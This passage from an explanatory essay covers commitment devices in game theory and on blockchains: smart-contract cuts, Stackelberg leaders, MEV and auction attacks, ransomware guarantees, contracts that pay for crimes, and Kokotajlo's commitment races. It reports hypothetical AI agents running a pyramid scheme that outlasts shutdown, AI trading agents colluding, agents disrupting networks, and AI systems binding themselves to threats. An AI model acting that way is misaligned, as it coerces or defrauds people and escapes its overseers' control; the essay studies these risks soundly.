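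Carrying out the threat would cause agent 1 an infinite loss, but the threat works as well as one that would cause only a tiny loss. This is true only if agent 2 is certain to understand the threat and comply.

### A commitment as a cut in the game tree

The model behind this example comes from *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021). The paper draws a game as a tree, in which each node is a decision by one agent, each branch is a move, and each ending has a payoff for everyone. A smart contract can contain any code, so an agent could deploy infinitely many contracts, but the other agents only care which moves a contract leaves to the agent that deployed it. The paper therefore treats a commitment as a cut, in which an agent deletes some of the branches at its own nodes. The cut must leave a way to finish the game from every remaining node. If an agent cannot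 tell two nodes apart, it must make the same cut at both.

In the coin game, agent 1 has only one decision that matters, after agent 2 has kept the coin. It can destroy or spare, so there are three possible cuts:

| What agent 1 deletes | What agent 2 does | Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps the coin | (0, 1) |
| "Destroy" | Keeps the coin | (0, 1) |
| "Spare" | Hands it over | (1, 0) |

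We add a node at the top of the tree where agent 1 chooses among these three versions of the game, then solve the larger tree backwards from its endings. Agent 1 chooses the last version. This solution is subgame perfect, whereas the threat in the original game failed that test. Agent 1 is no more willing to destroy itself than before, but it now makes the decision earlier, when committing is to its advantage.

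### Stackelberg and reverse Stackelberg leaders

In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed a market where a dominant firm fixes its output before its rival does. A Stackelberg leader commits to an action or a strategy, and the follower observes the commitment and responds as well as it can. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one agent a contract makes it a Stackelberg leader, as in the coin game.

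A reverse Stackelberg leader commits to a response to each thing the follower may do or commit to. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model this by letting the leader's contract depend on the follower's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stackelberg leader that binds itself to cooperate gets 0, because the follower defects, and one that binds itself to defect gets 1. A reverse Stackelberg leader can get 3 by binding itself to cooperate if the follower has bound itself to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. With the 60% program, it would get 4.2.

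Landis and Schwartzbach call a commitment absolute if it is irrevocable and can depend on the content of other commitments. Their example is the letters of last resort, in which a new British prime minister secretly tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. If the enemy knew that the prime minister had ordered retaliation, the letter would deter a strike in the ordinary Stackelberg way. But if the enemy's spies can read the letter, and the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike if it finds an order to retaliate, the prime minister must choose between provoking an attack and leaving Britain undefended. If Britain had committed first, it could have made the same kind of demand on the enemy.

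Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that deploying the first contract is never a disadvantage, because an agent can always deploy an empty one.

### What the first committer can obtain

Drawing the full tree of cuts soon becomes impossible. The number of cuts can grow exponentially with the size of the game, and each further commitment adds another exponential increase. But for two agents who always know which moves have been made, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a shortcut. Their algorithm works backwards from the endings and finds, at each node, which endings agent 1 can induce if it commits first and agent 2 second. Landis and Schwartzbach give a simpler version, built on this definition:

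threaten(*A*, *B*) = {*x* in *A* : some *y* in *B* is worse than *x* for agent 2}

These are the endings in *A* that agent 2 would accept to avoid some ending in *B*. The algorithm has three rules.

1. At an ending, agent 1 can induce that ending.
2. At a node where agent 1 moves, it can induce whatever it could induce on either branch. It can also induce any other ending below the node that agent 2 prefers to one of these. Agent 1 demands that agent 2 bind itself to play towards that ending, and uses the worse one as the threat.
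3. At a node where agent 2 moves, agent 1 can induce an ending on one branch only if it could already induce it there and agent 2 prefers it to something agent 1 can induce on the other branch. Otherwise agent 2 would take the other branch.

At the top of the tree, agent 1 picks its favourite ending from the set.

In the coin game, we start at the node after agent 2 has kept the coin. Agent 1 moves there, so it can induce either (0, 1) or annihilation. Agent 2 moves at the node above, where it can instead hand over the coin, which leads to (1, 0). From this node, agent 1 can induce (1, 0) because agent 2 prefers 0 to annihilation, and (0, 1) because agent 2 prefers 1 to 0. Agent 1 can no longer induce annihilation, since agent 2 could avoid it by handing over the coin. Agent 1 therefore picks (1, 0).

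If agent 2 commits first, we run the algorithm with the roles swapped. The set is the same, but now agent 2 picks from it and binds itself to keep the coin whatever agent 1 does. A later threat could then only lead agent 1 to destroy itself for no gain.

The original 2021 algorithm is slightly different. It tracks two sets at each node, the endings agent 1 can induce and the endings the two agents could reach together. Both versions give the same answer for the coin game, but their answers can differ when agent 2 moves twice in a row. Suppose agent 2 can either stop with a payoff of 1 or continue and choose between payoffs of 5 and 6. Agent 1 never moves, so it can't make agent 2 settle for 5. The original algorithm, as printed, still includes the 5 because at the top node it compares the 5 only with the 1. The later version correctly returns only the 6.

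For two agents, the later version allows any outcome that gives agent 2 at least its floor from the commitment folk theorem. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the players reach, but here agent 1 chooses. In the outage game, B's floor is −10, so if A commits first, it can demand the payment of 9, and it could demand almost 10 if the game allowed such a payment. If B commits first to never paying, A has no reason to attack and B loses nothing.

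### Who binds first in an ultimatum

The ultimatum game over 100 units favours the proposer because the responder's threat to refuse is empty. A commitment device can reverse this. If the responder first binds itself to refuse anything under 99, and the proposer can see this, the proposer does best to offer 99 and keep 1. But if the proposer has already bound itself to offer 1, the device doesn't help the responder, which would get nothing by refusing.

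| Who can commit | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99 | 1 |
| Responder only | 1 | 99 |
| Both, responder first | 1 | 99 |
| Both, proposer first | 99 | 1 |

These figures apply when each agent sees any earlier commitment before it acts. If both agents commit at the same time, their demands may be incompatible and they may both get nothing.

The responder's advantage depends on the proposer learning its minimum. In *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen (2007) studied an evolutionary model in which responders have fixed minimums and proposers may learn them. Responders' share grew as correct information became likelier and cheaper to get. In theory, a proposer that can learn the minimum for free should always do so and then offer just enough to meet it. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan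 (2007) gave people this choice, and more proposers looked as the experiment went on. Each proposer has a reason to look once the minimum is fixed, although proposers as a group would do better if responders knew that proposers couldn't look.

An agent can therefore gain by committing not to look at the other's demand. Poulsen and Roos tested this in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), using a game in which two players each demand part of 100 points. Each gets what it demanded if the total is at most 100, and otherwise both get nothing. If B sees A's demand before making its own, A can demand 99 or 100 and B can do no better than take what is left. But if A knows that B won't see its demand, neither player has a first-mover advantage, and Poulsen and Roos expected them to settle on an even split.

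The share of B players who chose not to look rose from under 40% at first to more than 85% after 15 rounds. In another version of the experiment, where A could not see whether B had chosen to look, only 18% of B players on average chose not to. The theory predicts this, since an unseen decision not to look cannot change A's demand. To protect itself this way, an AI agent would need to prove that it has not read a message, which may be harder than proving that it has.

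### Noisy and costly observation

So far the second agent has always observed the first agent's commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the first mover's advantage disappears if there is even slight noise in the observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game much like Bagwell's own example. Each player chooses S or C, and the leader's payoff comes first:

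| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's move. If the follower sees that move before choosing, the leader plays S and gets 4.80. If they move at the same time, the leader is better off with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

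Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat any signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then get 6.40 by switching to C, so both playing S is not an equilibrium. Both playing C is an equilibrium, because a follower who is certain of C also ignores the signal, and the leader then does best to play C. This is the outcome of the simultaneous game, and it is the only equilibrium outcome in pure strategies, where neither player randomises.

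Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out randomised play. With 1% noise, Huck and Müller's game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and about 49% of the time after a signal of C. A signal of C is equally likely to be a real C or an error, so it no longer makes sense to ignore it. As the noise shrinks, the outcome of this equilibrium approaches the one with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players choose among equilibria selects this equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all games, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game is nearly preserved when the noise is small.

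Huck and Müller's experiment supported the reply. They had 20 pairs at each of three noise levels, and each player met a new partner in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. People seem to need some practice to use noisy commitments, but they keep making them.

Bagwell's argument undermines promises but not threats like the one in the coin game. Suppose a buyer can bind itself to pay on delivery, but the seller's check of this commitment is slightly unreliable. If the seller is certain that the buyer has bound itself, it ships whatever the check shows. The buyer would then do better by not binding itself and keeping the money, so trade cannot be an equilibrium in pure strategies. In the coin game, if agent 2 is certain that agent 1 has armed its program, it hands over the coin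 whatever its check shows. Agent 1 gains nothing by leaving the program unarmed, because it never has to carry out a threat that works, so the extortion remains an equilibrium even when the check is slightly unreliable.

This equilibrium survives only weakly. The one where agent 1 makes no threat and agent 2 keeps the coin survives too. If deploying the program costs even a small fee, which Landis and Schwartzbach disregard, agent 1 would rather not deploy it when agent 2 will pay anyway. And if agent 2 might keep the coin by mistake, agent 1 risks annihilation for no gain by deploying it. Still, the equilibrium's survival suggests that accurate verification matters more for trade than for extortion, because only the promise gives its maker a reason to cheat when the other side believes it.

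A small cost of observation can have much the same effect as noise. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the action. A follower that is sure what it would see won't pay to look. But in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal. This equilibrium also involves randomising.

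A short public smart contract largely avoids both problems. Agents that use a language model to predict what a longer program will do, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies* proposes, can misread it. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test misread 12% of the strategies, slightly more than the error rate in Huck and Müller's noisier condition.

A threatener can avoid much of this difficulty. No general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do, but Landis and Schwartzbach note that a contract that forces its target to deploy a particular program need only check that the target has deployed exactly that text. An extra space could stop two cooperative CliqueBots from recognising each other, but the threatener can avoid this problem by giving the target the text to copy.

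### Simulating the other agent

An agent can also learn of a commitment by running a copy of the other agent and seeing what it does. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse games where one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's move in this way. They assume that the simulation is accurate and that the simulated player can't tell the simulation from the real game.

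In the main example, Alice must decide whether to trust a company's AI with her $100,000 in savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company can also instruct it to take everything. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. The company cheats 7% of the time, just often enough to make the simulation worth $7,000. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

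In other games, the simulated player gains at the simulator's expense. If the simulator is certain to simulate, the simulated player can choose its move knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt, which makes it a Stackelberg leader. In one example, the simulated player has a move that is better for it whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, it makes that move and gets 1, while the simulator gets 2. With simulation, it can choose its other move and force the simulator to adjust, so that it gets 2 and the simulator gets 1. If simulation is free, this outcome is a second equilibrium. If the simulator earns a small subsidy for simulating, it is the only one.

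Simulation makes new threats possible. If a responder is programmed to refuse anything under 99, a proposer that doesn't know this may offer 1, and the responder will refuse and get nothing, but a proposer that simulates the responder will offer 99. Kovařík and colleagues find the same shift in Chicken and similar games, where each player wants the other to back down. In these games, subsidised simulation removes the equilibrium that favours the simulator and leaves the one that favours the simulated player.

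In this model, only the simulated side makes threats. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always responds in its own best interest to what it sees, so it never carries out an empty threat. They note that this assumption limits their results. A simulator that could also bind itself to punish certain programs would be a reverse Stackelberg leader, and the advantage would return to whoever committed first.

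Simulation can also harm both players without any threat. In another example, two partners would each earn 100 from a joint business, and one then protects its earnings with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, it can steal the money. The partner choosing the password foresees this and refuses to start the business.

### Games that commitments cannot change

Landis and Schwartzbach ask which games are safe from such attacks. They call a game Stackelberg *k*-resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same whichever *k* agents can make absolute commitments, and in whatever order they make them. A game is fully resilient if its payoffs stay the same even when every agent can commit. The coin game is not even 1-resilient, because a single commitment by agent 1 changes the result. A game is trivially resilient if all agents have the same favourite outcome and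 would reach it without commitments. Resilience can also depend on details of the rules. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published escrow contracts with the same purpose and found that only one is resilient.

When there are two agents who can see all earlier moves, a designer can quickly test whether a game is 1-resilient by running the algorithm once for each order of commitment and comparing the results with the original equilibrium. There is probably no quick test for games in general. With three agents and some hidden information, deciding whether a game is 1-resilient is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The proof uses games that imitate a logic circuit. Agent 1's commitment sets the circuit's inputs, the other two agents' moves compute the output, and agent 1 gains only if some choice of inputs makes the output "true". Deciding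 whether such inputs exist is a standard NP-hard problem. With an unlimited number of agents, deciding whether a game is 1-resilient is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

This hardness gives potential victims little protection. An attacker needs only one threat that works, whereas a designer who wants to certify a large system has to rule out every threat. In a game like the coin game, a working threat is obvious.

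Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that resilience has "downward closure": if a game is resilient when *k* agents can commit, it is also resilient when fewer can. This may sound obvious, but an extra commitment can sometimes protect a victim, so taking it away might have exposed the victim to attack. They illustrate the problem with a game between three agents, whom we can call the threatener, the target and the bystander. The threatener moves first and decides which of the other two will choose the outcome. The numbers below only rank the outcomes for each agent, with 3 the best:

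| Who chooses | Outcome | Threatener | Target | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Usual | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Target | Concession | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bystander | Mild | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bystander | Harsh | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without commitments, the threatener lets the target choose, and the target picks the usual outcome. No single commitment can change this. The threatener wants the concession, but it moves before the target, so it can't punish a refusal.

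If the target can also commit, the threatener can demand that it bind itself to the concession in advance, and let the bystander choose the outcome if the target doesn't. The bystander would choose the harsh outcome, so the target gives in. The target would have been safe if it couldn't commit. It becomes worth threatening because it can prove that it has complied, like a voter who can prove how he voted.

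The bystander can prevent this by committing, before the other two do, to pick the mild outcome if the threatener makes its demand. The target would then prefer to refuse, which would leave the threatener with 1 instead of 2, so the threatener doesn't make the demand.

If the bystander commits last, it can't help. By then the target has either given in or refused, and if it has refused, the bystander must choose between mild and harsh. The target can foresee that the bystander will prefer harsh, so it gives in. The proof of downward closure generalises this case. If some agents can already change a game's outcome by committing, letting one more agent commit last may change the outcome again, but it can't restore the original one.

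## Extortion and forced prices through smart contracts

The victim in the coin game has no one else to deal with. Buyers in a market should be better protected, because they can reject one seller's terms and try another. But a seller that can commit first may be able to remove this protection without threatening the buyer.

The best-studied example is the market for space on a blockchain. Users' transactions wait in a public queue until a block producer, the operator whose turn it is to add the next block, includes them. A user who wants to swap currencies on a decentralised exchange, which is a smart contract, states the worst rate they will accept, since the rate may move while they wait. Bots exploit this by trading just before and just after the user, so the user gets the worst rate allowed and the bots keep most of the difference. These "sandwich attacks" are common and require no threats.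 Profits from choosing which transactions go into a block, and in what order, are called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

### A seller that threatens to give its goods away

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, ask how much more a block producer could take if it could also bind itself. They compare block producers to vendors along a one-way boardwalk, selling equally good popsicles that cost nothing to make. A buyer who pays *p* at stall *i* gets (1 − *p*)*d*^(*i* − 1), where *d* is a discount factor, so a free popsicle is worth 1 at the first stall and its value is multiplied by *d* at each later stall. The vendors set their prices at the same time, and the buyer sees them all before choosing.

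Suppose *d* is 0.9. A free popsicle from the second vendor is worth 0.9 to the buyer, so the first vendor can charge at most 0.1. In equilibrium, the second vendor charges nothing, the first charges 0.1, and the buyer keeps 0.9. If the buyer didn't mind waiting, competition would push the price down to zero.

Now suppose that everyone can make absolute commitments, with the first vendor committing first, then the other vendors, and finally the buyer. The first vendor deploys a contract with three rules:

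1. If any other vendor has committed to a price below 1, charge 0.
2. If all the others have committed to 1, and the buyer has committed to buy here and make a direct payment of 1, charge nothing more.
3. Otherwise, charge 1.

If the second vendor defies the contract and offers free popsicles, the first vendor's price drops to 0, and the buyer prefers a popsicle worth 1 now to one worth 0.9 later. The second vendor then sells nothing, just as it would if it charged 1 as instructed, so it gains nothing by undercutting. Once all the rivals have committed to a price of 1, the buyer can't gain more than 0 from any vendor and may as well pay the first. The first vendor's income rises from 0.1 to 1, and the buyer's gain falls from 0.9 to 0. The direct payment also saves the first vendor the fees and other losses of a sandwich attack.

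The first vendor's threat is aimed only at its rivals, and the buyer would benefit if the vendor carried it out. But if there are at least three vendors and the first had never existed, the buyer would have paid 0.1 at the second stall and kept 0.81. The buyer is therefore worse off because the first vendor exists, as a victim of extortion would be. The scheme also requires that the rivals can commit, since the first vendor needs proof that they will keep their prices high.

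The scheme's weak point is that the rivals get nothing whether they comply or not. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first vendor could give them a reason to comply by paying each compliant rival a little, or by paying one chosen at random. But the buyer could also pay rivals to defect if it could make offers before they commit. With ten rivals, the first vendor can promise them at most 0.1 each on average out of its takings of 1. The buyer needs only one rival to defect to get a free popsicle, so it could offer that rival more. The model excludes this defence because the buyer commits last.

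Landis and Schwartzbach believed the attack was "not feasible to deploy today", partly because most blockchains give programs a limited set of instructions. That obstacle may be shrinking. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that block builders now construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks with trusted computing, which doesn't have this limit. This shows that the hardware is in use, but not that block producers make their prices depend on one another's commitments.

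Sellers may also be able to keep prices up without such a device. Landis and Schwartzbach cite a study that found Bitcoin blocks were not always full even when transactions were waiting, which suggests that miners were holding back space to raise fees. Allen and colleagues describe research by Dou and colleagues in which profit-maximising AI trading agents colluded without communicating directly.

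### Bidders against the block producer

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach show how users in the same market could use commitments to avoid paying almost all of the tips they would normally offer a block producer for including their transactions.

In a small version of the model, three bidders, who value a slot at 25, 50 and 75, compete for two slots. Each winner pays its own bid. Normally, the two higher bidders each offer just over 25, enough to beat the lowest bidder, and the block producer collects about 50.

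Suppose the bidder with a value of 75 commits first. Its contract will bid a tiny amount if the other two commit to bidding even less, and otherwise bid just over 25 as usual. If the others comply, the leader is certain to get a slot and the other two enter a lottery for the second one. The middle bidder then has a half chance of a slot worth 50, which is about as good as paying 25 for a certain one, and the tiny bids make the lottery slightly better. The lowest bidder would otherwise get nothing, so it gains by joining.

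The bidder with a value of 25 can also lead, but it has to make a real threat. It commits to bidding just over 50 unless the others join the lottery, although the slot is worth only half as much to it. If it carried out the threat, the middle bidder would lose its slot and the highest bidder would have to pay more than 50. The table shows what each party gains, ignoring the tiny bids:

| | Bidder valuing a slot at 25 | Bidder valuing a slot at 50 | Bidder valuing a slot at 75 | Block producer |
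|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Highest bidder commits first | 12.5 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Lowest bidder commits first | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 0 |

Landis and Schwartzbach say that the attack benefits all the bidders, but their example contradicts this when the lowest bidder leads. In that case, the highest bidder would prefer the ordinary auction and complies only because defiance would leave it with 25. The lottery also reduces the total gain, from 125 to 112.5 in the first attack and to 87.5 in the second, because a slot can go to a bidder who values it less.

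In larger auctions, the leader can promise free slots to bidders who would otherwise refuse. Suppose there are *n* bidders and *m* slots, and the leader reserves *k* slots for itself and its chosen partners. The remaining bidders each have a chance of (*m* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*) in the lottery. Let *w* be the value of a slot to the highest bidder who would lose an ordinary auction, so that a winner has to pay about *w*. A bidder who values a slot at *v* prefers the lottery if

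*v*/*w* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

With 130 bidders, 100 slots and 20 reserved places, the right-hand side is about 3.7. Only bidders who value a slot at more than 3.7 times *w* would refuse, and the leader can give them reserved places. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions with up to 53% more bidders than slots.

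On Ethereum, users also pay a base fee, which the system destroys. The attack would leave this fee in place but take nearly all of the producer's tips. Like the popsicle attack, it is a theoretical result. It assumes that bidders can estimate one another's values and don't mind the risk of a lottery, and that the producer accepts the highest tips. The attack has a user commit first, so a producer could prevent it by first binding itself to refuse tips below a certain level. In the popsicle model, the block producer does commit first, and the user loses everything.

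### Side contracts and ransoms

Both attacks use a side contract, the term in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) for a contract that someone deploys to act for them in a game set up by another contract. In the escrow contract that Landis and Schwartzbach found was not resilient, the seller could use a side contract to force the buyer to reject an item that had already arrived, and the buyer would then lose its deposit.

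In an ordinary hack, such as the theft from The DAO, the attacker exploits a difference between what the code was supposed to do and what it does. Formal verification can find such differences, but the vulnerable escrow contract works exactly as written.

Landis and Schwartzbach also give ransomware as a familiar example of a side contract attack. The program encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to restore them. As in Schelling's hostage example, the victim will pay only if they expect to get the files back.

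A commitment device could make ransomware more profitable. Suppose a victim values their files at 100 and sees a 60% chance of getting them back after paying. The victim will pay at most 60. If a contract released the money only in exchange for a working key, the victim would pay up to 100. A victim who was going to pay anyway would welcome this guarantee, but it would give criminals a stronger reason to attack others.

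Such a guarantee would be less useful to someone who threatens to publish stolen files. A program can check that a key opens a file, but it usually can't check whether the thief has kept a copy, so the victim could pay and then face the same demand again.

Criminals have profited from ransomware without being able to guarantee that they will restore victims' files. *The Ring of Gyges* (Juels, Kosba and Shi, 2016) reports that the CryptoLocker ransomware, which took payment in Bitcoin, was said to have collected hundreds of millions of dollars. In theory, criminals would profit more if they could guarantee restoration.

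### Contracts that pay for crimes

Juels and colleagues focused mainly on a different problem, which is that criminals can't trust one another. Someone who hires a thief can't sue if the thief takes the money and disappears. Online reputation systems help a little, but they are fragile and the police often infiltrate them. A smart contract could hold the reward and release it automatically when the thief proves the job is done.

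Juels and colleagues called such a contract "commission-fair" if it guarantees that either the crime is committed and the criminal is paid, or neither happens. This is harder than arranging a fair exchange. For example, if a contract offers a reward for a company's secret signing key, the company could cancel the key, making it worthless, then hand it over and collect the reward itself.

They considered three types of crime: leaking secrets, stealing keys, and physical crimes such as arson or murder. In 2016, only contracts for leaked secrets could run efficiently on existing systems. Contracts for stolen keys needed more efficient cryptographic proofs, and those for physical crimes needed reliable feeds of news and other outside data.

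These contracts contain only promises, and both parties enter them willingly, but they harm someone else. A device that allowed promises and blocked threats would therefore not stop them, and neither would a rule that every party to the contract must consent.

Ten years later, Allen and colleagues still list AI-powered versions of these contracts as a future risk. A language model could supply one of the missing pieces by reading news reports and judging whether they match a criminal's claim. But the model could refuse if it is shown what the payment is for. This safeguard would fail if someone ran a judging service that accepted such requests. Investigators can also trace payments and blacklist the money, although privacy tools make this harder.

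### Giving agents their own money

So far, a human has offered the reward. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) considers what could happen if an AI agent offered it instead. The paper starts from four properties of blockchains: no single authority can easily control them, their records are very hard to change, their accounts don't carry real names, and they let strangers trade without trusting each other.

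Marino and Juels argue that these properties create three new ways for AI agents to do harm, and illustrate them with an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and responds by launching a pyramid scheme:

| Type of harm | What it means | In the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody can stop the agent's payments or contracts | The scheme keeps attracting victims even if someone shuts the agent down |
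| Anonymity | Nobody can tell who is responsible | Investigators can't trace the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an AI created it |
| Automaticity | Contracts pay collaborators without any need for trust | The agent uses its profits to offer rewards for further crimes |

Automaticity makes an agent's promises more credible, and autonomy could make its threats more credible too, because nobody could call them off. Marino and Juels don't develop the point about threats.

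The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and the best-known real case they describe is much milder. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency, promoted it online, and ended up with holdings worth over $1 million. This shows that an agent can make money with a wallet, but not that it will use the money to coerce anyone.

Marino and Juels acknowledge limits to their argument. Agents usually need an exchange to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and exchanges often check their customers' identities. The companies behind some major digital currencies can freeze funds. Public records can help investigators trace payments, and a blockchain's users have occasionally reversed transactions. Juels also co-wrote the 2016 paper and was an editor of the survey by Allen and colleagues, so the warnings in these three works are not independent.

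### How commitment devices have fared in practice

There is better evidence about how people attack the devices themselves. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) note that such devices have already been tested on blockchains with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Most of these researchers worked for organisations that build or invest in blockchains, but much of what they report is unflattering to the technology.

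The people who operate a commitment device may have their own interests. For example, a block producer can see users' orders before they become binding, simulate the results, and insert its own trades, but the users can't simulate the block producer.

Hiding the orders can create a different problem. Allen and colleagues explain that when a program that invests a group's money is public, outsiders can copy its strategy or trade against it, but keeping it private lets insiders exploit what they know. Fábrega and colleagues proved that this trade-off exists in two theoretical models and confirmed it in simulations using real blockchain data.

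Another problem is that most deployed commitment devices rely on penalties, such as a lost deposit, which fail when the gain from cheating exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million. An agent that has to trust a deposit should therefore consider the largest possible gain from cheating, even if the usual gain is small.

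Sun and colleagues also cite simulations of learning agents in which one agent learned to propose contract terms that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. The language models in CT-Bench did not exploit their advantage as fully.

Sun and colleagues predict that deployed agents will try to become Stackelberg leaders. They suggest that an agent might even disrupt the communication network to stop other agents' commitments from arriving. This could let an agent get ahead even if it can't commit faster than its rivals.

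## Commitment races and incompatible demands

In Landis and Schwartzbach's models, the rules fix the order in which agents commit. Outside such models, agents can usually choose when to commit, and if the first one gets the better deal, each has a reason to hurry. An agent that hurries may bind itself before it knows what the other agent wants or whether its own demand makes sense. If both hurry, they may bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is to share.

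### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how their present options arose. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they usually do best to give in once someone else has made a credible threat. Reputation often limits both tendencies. Even a purely calculating child may refuse to hand over lunch money, since giving in would invite more bullying. But a single encounter between powerful AI systems could matter so much that reputation would have little effect on their choices.

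When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. An agent is effectively first if the other adapts to its commitment, even if the other commits earlier in time. Suppose B predicts that A will demand 90 of 100 units at one o'clock, and B makes its own commitment at noon to fit that demand. A is then effectively first, and B might have done better to commit before thinking about A at all. Agents therefore have a reason to commit while they still know little about each other, even though this makes it harder to choose a good demand.

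Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing either to let a pot of money grow or to take the larger share and end the game. Both would gain by letting the pot grow for a long time, but each wants to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, agents as a group gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

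He imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Many years later they meet and go to war because their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

These two standards can lead to different splits. Suppose A and B divide 100 units, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B. That fraction is two thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will treat the other's claim as an attack.

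Kokotajlo presents his argument tentatively and doesn't say that disaster is the default outcome. He considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He also considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

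### Demanding 60 or 90 out of 100

John Nash's demand game, published in 1953, has the same rules as Poulsen and Roos's game, except that both players always name their shares of the 100 units at the same time. If they ask for more than 100 in total, both get nothing. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form an equilibrium, so the rules don't determine whether the players settle on 50–50 or 90–10. Both players demanding 100 is also an equilibrium, since a player who faces that demand gets nothing whatever it does.

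Nash narrowed down the possibilities by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. A player who asks for a little more then runs a higher risk of getting nothing. As this uncertainty shrinks, the players' demands approach the Nash bargaining solution, which is 50–50 if both value the units equally.

An agent with a commitment device has another option, which is to wait and see what the other does. Suppose each agent can either bind itself to a demand of 60 or wait. Two agents that wait split the units evenly, and an agent that waits while the other commits takes what is left. A's payoff comes first:

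| | B commits to 60 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 60 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one agent commits and the other waits, but two similar agents that can't see each other have no obvious way to decide who does which. In the remaining equilibrium, each agent commits with the same probability *p*. An agent will randomise only if committing and waiting give it the same average payoff. Committing gives 60(1 − *p*) and waiting gives 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.2.

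For any demand *d* between 50 and 100, the same calculation gives *p* = (*d* − 50)/50:

| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a collision | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 |

Agents commit more often when the demand is greedier, even though collisions are then more likely, because waiting leaves them with less. An agent that waits and meets a demand of 90 gets only 10, hardly better than the 0 it would get in a collision. A demand of 60 would leave it 40, which makes waiting much more attractive.

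### When agents choose their own demands

The rules set the demand in this example, but in Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), bargainers choose their own demands and then get a chance to back down. Each bargainer learns its penalty for backing down only after both have made their demands. A high demand can then be a reasonable gamble, because the other side's penalty may be small. If both penalties turn out to be large, there is no deal. The uncertainty matters. In a related model by Abhinay Muthoo (1996), both sides know the penalties from the start, the penalties rise with the size of the concession, and the bargainers reach an agreement.

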